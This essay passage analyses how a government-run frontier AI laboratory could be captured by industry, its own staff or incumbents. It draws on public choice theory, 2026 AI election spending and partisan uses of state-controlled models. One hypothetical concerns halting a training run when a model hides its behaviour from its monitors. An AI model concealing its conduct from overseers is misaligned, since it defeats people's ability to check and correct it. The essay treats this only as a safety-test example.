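An elected government can have a legitimate right to run a frontier AI laboratory and still run it for the benefit of someone other than the public. Political capture occurs when a public body serves the interests of an industry, its own staff or those in office instead of its stated purpose. Most theories of capture come from public choice, which studies politics by assuming that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests, much as economists assume buyers and sellers do.

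Public choice assumes that people act out of self-interest, which doesn't require bad intentions. An official who believes in an agency's work will want more money for it, and a sincere politician still has to win elections. Taken strictly, though, the assumption is false. One ballot almost never decides a national election, so purely self-interested people wouldn't bother to vote, yet more than 150 million Americans voted in 2024. Public choice is most useful for working out who would gain from distorting a decision. Finding out whether anyone did so is a separate and harder task.

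### Capture by industry

Suppose a safety rule would cost three AI companies $100 million each and would be worth $1 to each of 330 million people. The public would gain $330 million and the companies would lose $300 million, for a net benefit of $30 million. Suppose also that a $20 million lobbying campaign would defeat the rule. Any one of the companies would come out $80 million ahead by paying for the whole campaign itself. For a citizen, even an hour spent reading about the rule would be worth more than the dollar at stake. So the companies lobby, the public doesn't, and the rule is defeated.

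The economist Mancur Olson worked out this logic in a 1965 book and summarised it in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008). Members of a large group benefit whether or not they contribute, and no single contribution changes the outcome, so most people leave the work to others. Small groups organise more easily. Three hundred companies losing $1 million each would be almost as helpless as the citizens, because none would pay $20 million to save $1 million. They would need an association that could make its members pay. There are only about half a dozen leading frontier developers, so they could manage without one.

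Even if the rule were worth $1,000 to each citizen, one person's letter to Congress would change almost nothing. But higher stakes attract journalists, ambitious politicians and rich donors, who may organise the public for reasons of their own.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler concluded that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. In exchange, they give politicians votes and money. They seldom want cash subsidies, which they would have to share with every newcomer, and prefer rules that keep newcomers out. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed a new trunk line since 1938.

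Stigler's statistical tests were less impressive than his examples. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Both results fit his theory. But states also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, which a government trying only to protect its roads would also do. Stigler then looked at eleven licensed occupations, from barbers to vets, expecting the larger and more urban ones to win licensing laws earlier. More than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

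A public frontier laboratory would deal with a very concentrated industry. It would probably buy most of its chips from Nvidia and, unless it built its own data centres, rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Google also trains rival models. These suppliers would gain from bigger training runs, whether or not they were wise. They would also gain from security requirements that only they could meet, which would be a new kind of the entry barrier Stigler described.

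Capture does not require bribery. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's worldview and sincerely believe they serve the public by advancing its agenda. This can happen where officials depend on suppliers for technical advice, or where staff move between labs and government. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief, Pete Hegseth, appointed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Blake Masters, a protégé of the investor Peter Thiel, to a defence advisory board, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Andreessen invests in AI, and his appointment gives him access to officials, but it is not evidence of how he uses that access.

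Companies may also seek state involvement. Kalash worries that a small public stake gives a company political protection, and the reported motive for OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake lends this some support. A news report reproduced in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the offer, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, as an attempt to defuse pressure in Washington. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that such a fund would mainly insure AI companies against regulation and Chinese competition. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, claims that the labs want government involvement to escape lawsuits, though he is not a neutral observer because Palantir sells to the government.

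### Capture by the staff

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, published *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* in the same year as Stigler's article. He assumed that the head of a public bureau wants the largest possible budget, because pay, rank, power and reputation tend to grow with it. The legislature knows roughly what the bureau's work is worth, but only the bureau knows the minimum cost of doing it. The bureau can therefore offer the legislature a single take-it-or-leave-it package.

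Suppose each training run costs a state laboratory $10 billion. Congress values the first run at $19 billion, the second at $13 billion, the third at $9 billion and the fourth at $5 billion. If Congress knew the costs and could choose freely, it would buy two runs and gain $12 billion. The director instead offers four runs or none. Four runs are worth $46 billion and cost $40 billion, so Congress still gains $6 billion and accepts. The laboratory does twice as many runs as it should, the same result as in Niskanen's simplest algebraic case.

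Real legislatures are less passive than Niskanen's model assumes. Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out in 1983 that a legislature can hide how much it values a bureau's work and make the bureau state its prices first. Niskanen later accepted that officials may care less about the total budget than about the part they can spend as they like. Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials often prefer interesting work in a small elite unit to running a big one. AI researchers seem to fit this description, so the staff of a state laboratory might pull it towards the research they find most exciting even if its budget stayed flat.

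Either motive would favour visible capability. A director can present a better model at a budget hearing, but a model that the laboratory held back would do little to support a request for money. A safety office whose funding depends on fear of AI, however, has a reason to exaggerate the danger. A laboratory with both kinds of staff might build bigger models while issuing stronger warnings about them.

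### Capture by those in office

In *Politicians and Firms* (1994), Shleifer and Vishny argued that politicians run state companies to win support, disputing the textbook view that these companies correct market failures. French politicians chose to build the Concorde rather than a jet with a wider market. Italian state companies built plants in the south, where the ruling Christian Democrats were strong. The French state bank Crédit Lyonnais lost billions on dubious loans to friends of the Socialist Party. Shleifer and Vishny argued that the waste was widely known and lasted because it won political support. Such favours may also become more common before elections, a pattern linked to short electoral horizons.

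Their model is a bargain between a politician and a firm's manager. The politician wants the firm to hire people it doesn't need, at a cost of wL (the wage times the number of surplus workers). The Treasury may pay the firm a subsidy, t. Private owners hold a share α of the firm's profits, and the Treasury holds the rest. The net cost to the Treasury is then

T = αt + (1 − α)wL

The same formula applies to a badly placed data centre. Suppose a site in a favoured district costs an AI laboratory $100 million more than the best site. If the state owns the laboratory outright, α is zero and the Treasury loses $100 million, whatever subsidy it pays. If the laboratory is wholly private and free to refuse, α is one and the politician must offer its owners at least $100 million to accept the site, so the public pays in both cases. Shleifer and Vishny show that if politicians and managers can bargain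 without limit, including through bribes, who owns or controls the firm makes no difference to efficiency.

The result changes when private investors own the profits but the politician gives the orders. With 95% of the shares in private hands and no subsidy, the Treasury loses only $5 million on the badly placed site, and the investors lose the other $95 million. The politician has less reason to hold back from pressuring the firm when other people bear most of the loss. This is why Shleifer and Vishny find that selling a firm's profits to private owners while keeping political control makes the firm less efficient and increases corruption.

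Combining a small public stake with a strong veto looks worse than either full public ownership or none. A golden share is the extreme case. The Trump administration held one in U.S. Steel that gave the Treasury no share of the profits, and used it to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

The broader theory has only patchy empirical support. In *State Ownership and Corruption*, Billon and Gillanders (2015) tested one prediction from a simplified version and found that each extra percentage point of state ownership was associated with firms paying about $125 less in bribes a year. This fits the model, but it is a correlation and provides little evidence about whether politicians steer firms.

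A state laboratory would give politicians construction jobs, power contracts and research centres to hand out. In 2026, though, they might have gained more by keeping data centres away from their voters. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November. Either way, a badly placed building mostly wastes money. The greater danger to a safety mission is that a politician who can choose the site may also be able to choose the release date or use the model against opponents.

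### What AI money bought in 2026

Any public laboratory would answer to a Congress that money from the AI industry had helped to elect. Most of the industry's organised political spending in 2026 went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan reports, from filings reviewed by Fortune, that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Public First supports stricter safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition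 that none of the money went to elections.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Writer Molly White's tracker found a smaller total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The difference may come partly from races outside Congress. The biggest individual donors also gave far beyond the two networks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts Andreessen and Horowitz's combined election giving at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million.

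| Who spent | Amount | On what | Result | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Over $8.1 million | Against Alex Bores, Democratic House primary, New York | Bores lost | Stan |
| Public First | About $15 million | For Bores | Bores lost | Stan |
| Two committees linked to Leading the Future | $4.8 million | For Darline Graham, Republican, Senate, South Carolina | Graham lost | Stan |
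| Leading the Future | Over $2 million | For Byron Donalds, Republican, governor of Florida | Donalds won | NDTV Profit |
| A Public First committee | Over $1.6 million | For Valerie Foushee, Democratic House primary, North Carolina | Foushee won | Miller and colleagues |
| Elon Musk | About $224 million | For Republicans in Texas | Democrats won nearly every statewide race | Miller and colleagues |

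Musk's company builds frontier models, but his interests in politics go well beyond AI, so his spending is weak evidence about the AI industry.

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Those win rates are very weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

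The race against Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, was the networks' biggest fight and perhaps an expensive victory for Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. The network's only named Democratic funder later said he would not give again.

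These results only partly fit Olson's logic. The industry was divided rather than one small group with a shared interest, and the network tied to Anthropic outspent the one tied to OpenAI's president. The diffuse public also took part. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, and dozens of Democrats won after running against the technology industry.

But laws are drafted over years, with far fewer people watching than during an election. Money is also more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A company that wanted to cut a competing public laboratory's funding, or win its contracts, would need help from only a few members of the relevant committees.

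### Would private ownership avoid it?

Adam Thierer, who made the R Street Institute's case against nationalising AI, opposes every form of government control, from full ownership to a small equity stake. He argues that central control replaces an open market, where thousands of entrepreneurs try out different ideas, with the choices of a small circle of officials and well-connected companies, so firms put their effort into pleasing politicians. He cites OECD reports that state-owned companies suffer from politically motivated interference and can be used for patronage and political finance. He also cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board under President Carter and concluded that capture there was so entrenched that the government had to abolish the agency.

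The OECD evidence supports Thierer directly. The airline evidence is awkward for him, because the airlines that the board regulated were mostly private. Kahn argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public's interest with the health of the existing companies. That could happen to any agency that licenses OpenAI and Google, so defenders of public control can reply that private labs can capture their regulators too. Having few rules would not show that the industry had no influence, either. Moss and Carpenter think that companies now put more effort into weakening regulation than into acquiring the protective kind that Stigler described.

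Thierer prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. This is a good defence against capture for many uses of AI, since a rule covering every software company is harder for a few of them to capture. But a general rule is unlikely to require a developer to withhold one dangerous model. A rule that did would apply to very few companies, and they would be by far the best organised lobby on the subject.

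Capture is worse when a country has only one lab. If a lobby captures the regulator of six private labs, one of them can still refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. If it captures the country's only lab, no other lab can refuse. This is a strong argument against a state monopoly but a much weaker one against a public lab that competes with private ones. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns that the evidence of political distortion is so strong that people are tempted to think regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses, although sometimes it is not.

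### How to prove capture

People often allege capture whenever regulation fails or a company profits from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word for cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. Offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong.
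2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation probably comes closest, and even there they question the evidence for the third part. A supposedly classic case falls far short. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later scholars assumed that existing stations had arranged this to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had, and listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

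Capture can also be weak or strong. In the invented example, the safety rule had a net value of $30 million. If lobbyists add loopholes that destroy $10 million of its value without reducing what it costs, the rule is still worth $20 million, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If the loopholes destroy $40 million, the public would be better off with no rule, and the capture is strong. The remedy for weak capture is to repair the rule. Only strong capture justifies scrapping or replacing it, and Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare.

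Judging whether the industry's election money captured American AI policy in 2026 requires a standard for the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that we infer it from the laws Congress has passed, but Congress had passed no general statute on frontier AI. A critic could instead propose that independent experts should test the most capable models before release. Many people would dispute that standard, but the test for capture requires only that a standard be open to dispute.

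The claim then fails on its second part. Leading the Future spent more than $50 million and did not get the national rulebook it wanted. It may well be happy that Congress has passed no strict law, but the filibuster, the threat of a veto and ordinary inertia could explain that just as well as its spending. Its clearest attempt to buy a political ally may have backfired. After the network ran advertisements for Donalds in Florida, he came out in favour of the state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

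The industry's intent and action are easy to show, since the network advertises its aims and must disclose its spending. Showing that the money caused anything is much harder, particularly with Public First spending more on the other side. The claim is therefore unproven, though it could be true. Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict standard will miss some real cases. Once the new Congress sits in January, people will be able to compare the wording of its bills before and after lobbying.

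For a public laboratory, the test would need to cover staff and politicians as well as industry. Carpenter and Moss allow for other interest groups, such as labour unions, so this is a modest extension. In their book, Christopher Carrigan studies the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator that was widely cited as an example of capture after the 2010 Gulf oil spill. He found that some of the pressure in favour of industry came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. Congress could do the same by telling a laboratory both to beat China and to hold back dangerous models. A bad release might then look like capture even though the laboratory was following one of those two instructions.

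A law that put the safety mission first would provide the standard for the first part of the test. The other two parts require records of what the laboratory decided and who pressed for it. The public never got such records for the June export order against Anthropic.

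## Short electoral horizons

Even if no industry, staff or party has captured a state AI laboratory, the politicians in charge might neglect safety despite wanting to avoid a catastrophe, because they face voters every few years. A politician's electoral horizon is the period, usually up to the next election, within which results count for them. Safety work takes money and time now, while the accidents it prevents might have happened years later.

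### Two ways to break a promise

A government might promise to halt a training run if the model fails a test, for example by hiding its behaviour from the people monitoring it. Two economic theories from the 1970s explain why a government might make such a promise sincerely and then break it.

In William Nordhaus's 1975 model of the political business cycle, unemployment falls fairly quickly when a government stimulates the economy, but most of the inflation comes later. Voters judge the government mainly by the recent past, so a government that wants to win stimulates the economy before an election and cools it down afterwards, which leaves voters time to forget the pain. Nordhaus (1989) traced the theory to the fact that "voters care about the economy while politicians care about power".

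Suppose a government's AI model fails a safety test three months before an election. Halting training would cost $6 billion in idle computers and delayed products, and voters would notice at once. Continuing would carry a 5% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, so the public would be better off with a halt. But if only a tenth of that risk falls before the election, a government that cares only about winning would weigh an expected loss of $1 billion against $6 billion and continue. The same government might well halt training a year after winning, when most of the risk would fall within its own term.

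Nordhaus assumes that politicians are cynical, but his argument also applies to sincere ones. A minister who believes the opposition would run the laboratory recklessly has a good reason to delay an unpopular halt until after the election.

The evidence for Nordhaus's original theory is mixed. In *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years*, Drazen (2001) found the case for election-year booms created by monetary policy unconvincing and thought taxes and spending were a likelier tool. Adi Brender and Drazen later found that election-year deficits came mainly from new democracies, where voters and the press had less experience detecting such manipulation. In Turkey, Economic Research Forum's *Elections and economic cycles* (2020) reports no election cycle in local government budgets since the early 2000s, but finds one in lending by state-owned banks that varies with provincial politics.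 Politicians may prefer the tools that are hardest for the public to monitor.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes time inconsistency, a problem that can arise without elections. A plan that is best when a government announces it may stop being best once people have acted on it. In one of the paper's examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for dams there. People build anyway because they expect the government to find it worthwhile to protect the houses once they exist. The government then builds the dams, as they expected.

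The promise to halt can fail in the same way. Suppose a halt still costs $6 billion, but the chance of an accident after a failed test is only 2%, an expected loss of $4 billion. Once the model has failed, carrying on is the better choice by $2 billion. But the promise also affects how carefully staff prepare for the test. If they believe a failed test will end the run, they prepare carefully and the model fails 10% of the time. If they expect the government to give way, they take less care and it fails 40% of the time. A government that always keeps its promise loses $0.6 billion on average (10% of $6 billion). One that decides afresh after each failure loses $1.6 billion (40% of $4 billion), even though carrying on is the better choice each time.

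A government can have reason to break its promises even when nobody is greedy or shortsighted. The economist Nancy Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests. A private lab can also find reasons to abandon a promise, under pressure from investors rather than voters. An elected government faces the added difficulty that its successor never made the promise. The best-known remedy is to give the decision to an independent body, as many countries do with central banks.

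### What American voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward prevention. They compared US county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. They removed national swings and looked at changes within each county, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the results.

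Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness produced no detectable gain in votes. The estimates were slightly negative, and even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was less than a sixth of the effect of relief.

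Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and wear. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for the projects the government funded, which were probably the most urgent, so additional projects would have returned less. But they would have had to return far less to justify spending so little on preparedness relative to relief.

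Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters are myopic in the sense that they will not reward spending on a disaster that has not happened yet. Short memories alone would not explain the results, because spending in the last year before an election counted for no more than earlier spending, and voters also ignored preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term. They rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals. If Healy and Malhotra are right, longer terms of office would not give politicians much more reason to invest in AI safety.

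### State banks before elections

Politicians do not necessarily act on the bad incentives that voters can create. In *Politicians and banks*, Dinç (2005) looked for direct evidence that they do by studying government-owned banks. The main sample covered the ten largest banks in each of 36 countries, 19 of them emerging markets, from 1994 to 2000. A bank counted as government-owned if the state controlled at least 20% of it. Dinç compared how lending changed in election years at state and private banks in the same country, since a boom or a crisis would affect both.

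Dinç found that state banks in emerging markets increased their lending in election years relative to private banks. The gap was about 11% of a state bank's loans, or 0.5% of the median country's GDP per bank per election. It did not appear in the year before or after an election, and it remained after controlling for growth, inflation, exchange rates and budget deficits.

The result has weak points. In the main estimate, more than half of the gap comes from slower loan growth at private banks rather than faster growth at state banks, although the private-bank estimate is imprecise. In two of the three alternative samples, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Dinç found no effect in developed economies, but the test may have been too weak to detect one, partly because many state banks there belong to local governments. The main sample did not include Britain or the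 United States because neither had a state-owned bank among its ten largest.

*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) offers the closest parallel to a government postponing a halt to dangerous AI. It examined large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years, and governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. Officials had the power to intervene but apparently waited until the election was over.

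### What carries over to AI

The benefits of prevention are also hard for voters to see in AI policy, probably harder than in disaster policy. Nearly all American counties suffered some disaster damage in the three years before any given election, yet voters did not reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra could at least calculate what preparedness was worth because floods recur, but nobody can calculate the value of halting a training run.

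Dinç also gives two reasons why banks are especially open to political use. Outsiders cannot tell a good loan from a bad one, and the cost of a bad loan stays hidden until it falls due. If a state laboratory cut its safety testing short to meet a deadline, this would be hard to detect for similar reasons, since outsiders could not inspect the tests and the damage might come years later.

Fear of blame for a visible accident would still push politicians towards caution. Voters can judge incompetence harshly even after a natural disaster. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that early coverage of the botched response influenced voters more than the spending did.

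AI is also far more prominent than flood maps. In NBC's exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Healy and Malhotra point out that governments spent heavily, perhaps too heavily, on airport security after the September 2001 attacks because passengers could see it. Voters might likewise reward a visible AI safety measure, such as switching off a famous model, and ignore less visible work, such as writing better tests.

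The Dinç result also concerns loans, which most people like getting. Voters in 2026 are less certain to welcome a more powerful model, since most American adults think AI is developing too fast. A government could even gain votes by delaying a safe model. Short horizons therefore distort the timing of decisions more predictably than they encourage recklessness, and whether they hurry or delay a release depends on what the public wants that year.

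### What changes of government have done

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results. The order needed no vote in Congress, which made it quick to issue and easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

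The public bodies that test AI models survived under new names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
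| --- | --- | --- |
| New remit in 2025 | Voluntary tests with industry, "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, foreign models, opposing burdensome foreign rules | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, but not bias or free speech |
| Last change of governing party before the renaming | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Annual budget in 2026 | $10 million | About eight times as much |

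Both bodies kept their work on dangerous capabilities, which matters most to a safety mission, although their new names suggest a retreat from safety. Labour inherited the British institute from the Conservatives in 2024, kept it, and renamed it seven months later without another election, so the renaming wasn't really an effect of elections. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

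The American centre has done much worse. The budget comparison comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, November 2026), which describes a tiny office that has lost staff and stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of the centre's parent institute to run it temporarily. Officials have recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention.

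The 2024 election explains the revoked order fairly well, since the new president cancelled his predecessor's policy at once. It explains the centre's troubles in 2026 less well, because they came about a year and a half into a single administration. Time inconsistency may have contributed, as the government could always find something more urgent than a small testing office, but ordinary mismanagement would look much the same from outside.

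A law would be harder to reverse than an executive order. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Trump has refused to slow development. MeriTalk quotes him as writing that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches. Re-election cannot be his motive, because the constitution bars him from running again. In the simplest version of Nordhaus's theory, a president in his last term should be freer to weigh long-term effects. Trump may believe what he says, want results while he is in office, or care about his party's chances in 2028.

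### What the 2026 midterms may change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Democrats will have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) lists 237 House seats for them as of 11 November, with 51 races uncalled. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Democrats cannot override Trump without Republican help, because winning every uncalled race would bring them to only 288 House seats.

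The first change will probably be more scrutiny. Democrats will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the commerce committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari goes much further, calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

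A pause has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump holds the veto. A larger budget for the testing centre is more plausible, because Democrats will control which spending bills reach the floor and $10 million is small enough to multiply with little opposition, though the president must still sign the bills. National Law Review expects attention to turn quickly to the 2028 presidential race, and thinks comprehensive legislation may not pass unless there is a major AI incident. Healy and Malhotra found the same pattern with floods. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts expect AI companies to keep spending heavily in 2027 regardless.

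### Elections also correct mistakes

Defenders of elected control can answer that the midterms show elections holding the government accountable. Voters who disliked its approach to AI, among many other things, replaced its majority in Congress two years after giving it one. They cannot remove the management of a private lab in the same way.

Democracies often correct their mistakes after a shock. Experts had warned for years that the levees in California's Central Valley were unsafe, but little happened until Hurricane Katrina. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, as did 67% of those in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from it directly. But this correction depended on a disaster happening elsewhere. If the Central Valley had flooded first, the bond would have come too late, and with AI some mistakes may be impossible to reverse.

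Public attention also fades after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named them as the top concern. The questions were not identical, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain most of the fall. The city's earlier levee project began after a hurricane in 1965 and was due to finish in 1978, but it was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

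Governments may be able to make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s the US federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in participating counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra cannot rule out other causes. The incoming Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake hit the Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

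Some democracies sustain long programmes. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, successive Dutch governments built dams and storm barriers, opening the last major barrier in 1997. Norway created a fund for its oil revenue in 1990 without a disaster to prompt it, and governments of both left and right have kept saving for decades. But Dutch voters can see the barriers and Norwegians can look up their fund's value, whereas a public AI laboratory that quietly held back a dangerous model would have much less to show voters.

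## Partisan use of a publicly controlled model

A government that ran a frontier laboratory could use it to win elections and weaken its rivals. Partisan use is the use of a public body or its AI to help those in office or harm their opponents. It can occur even when safety work in the narrow sense is good, since officials could test a model thoroughly and protect it well from theft while using it against the opposition.

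### Four ways to do it

Those in office could shape the model's answers. The easiest method is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Whoever runs the service can do this in minutes without owning or retraining the model, and users can catch it by asking the same question before and after the change. Officials who control training can alter the model itself by choosing the examples it learns from. Outsiders would find that harder to spot because there may be no earlier version to compare, although they could still compare the model with any rivals.

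Officials could also decide who gets access. A president might give friendly companies the best model months before anyone else, or keep it from a state that the other party governs. The government could do this if it owned the model or had the power to block or license releases. People who are refused access will know it, but may not know why or who received it instead.

To use the model against political opponents, officials would need a copy running on government systems and no developer with the right to object. They might then have it search tax records, travel data and old speeches for something to prosecute or leak. The targets might never find out, so the most likely witnesses are government staff. In 1972 the Nixon White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz,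 who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. If a model could do such investigations by itself, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

A government can punish developers who refuse its demands without controlling their model. It can cancel contracts, restrict exports, open investigations or warn other customers away. The developer notices immediately and can go to court. In a state laboratory, the equivalent punishment would be dismissal, which is less visible, so it matters most whether the law protects the person dismissed.

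Most of the American record from 2025 and 2026 concerns private companies under government pressure. It is useful evidence about what officials want from AI models and how far they will go to get it, but weaker evidence about state-run laboratories, because the companies could object.

### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that limits which large language models federal agencies may buy. A model must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, and be a neutral, nonpartisan tool. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user has prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

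The government justified the order by saying that some models had already put ideology ahead of accuracy. The order gives three examples without naming the products. One is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, in generated pictures. That matches Google's Gemini, whose pictures of people Google suspended in February 2024 after users complained. Any government, whatever its politics, has a fair interest in not buying a model with that fault.

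The order is also milder than its title suggests. A supplier can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. Under the order, agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The president wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that companies change their products to win lucrative government contracts, and that the changes then reach everyone. The order's idea of neutrality is also one-sided, because the only ideology it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study and dispute both concepts, and a model that accurately summarised their work might satisfy the duty to be truthful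 but still look ideological to an official. Since an agency that ends a contract for non-compliance can charge the supplier the cost of removing the model, a cautious supplier would probably have its model avoid the subject.

None of this proves that any company changed a model. For a public laboratory, the most revealing part of the order is that agencies must apply its two principles to models they buy but can choose whether to apply them to models they develop themselves. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that was to write the detailed guidance, only had to list factors for agencies to consider when making that choice. The guidance could also exempt national security systems. The order gives citizens no right to sue over models that agencies buy or develop.

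### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's AI for "all lawful purposes". The company refused to allow its use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, according to the radio station WFMD. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting either and pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the uses than about who should be able to forbid them. Trump said the country would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights.

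The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

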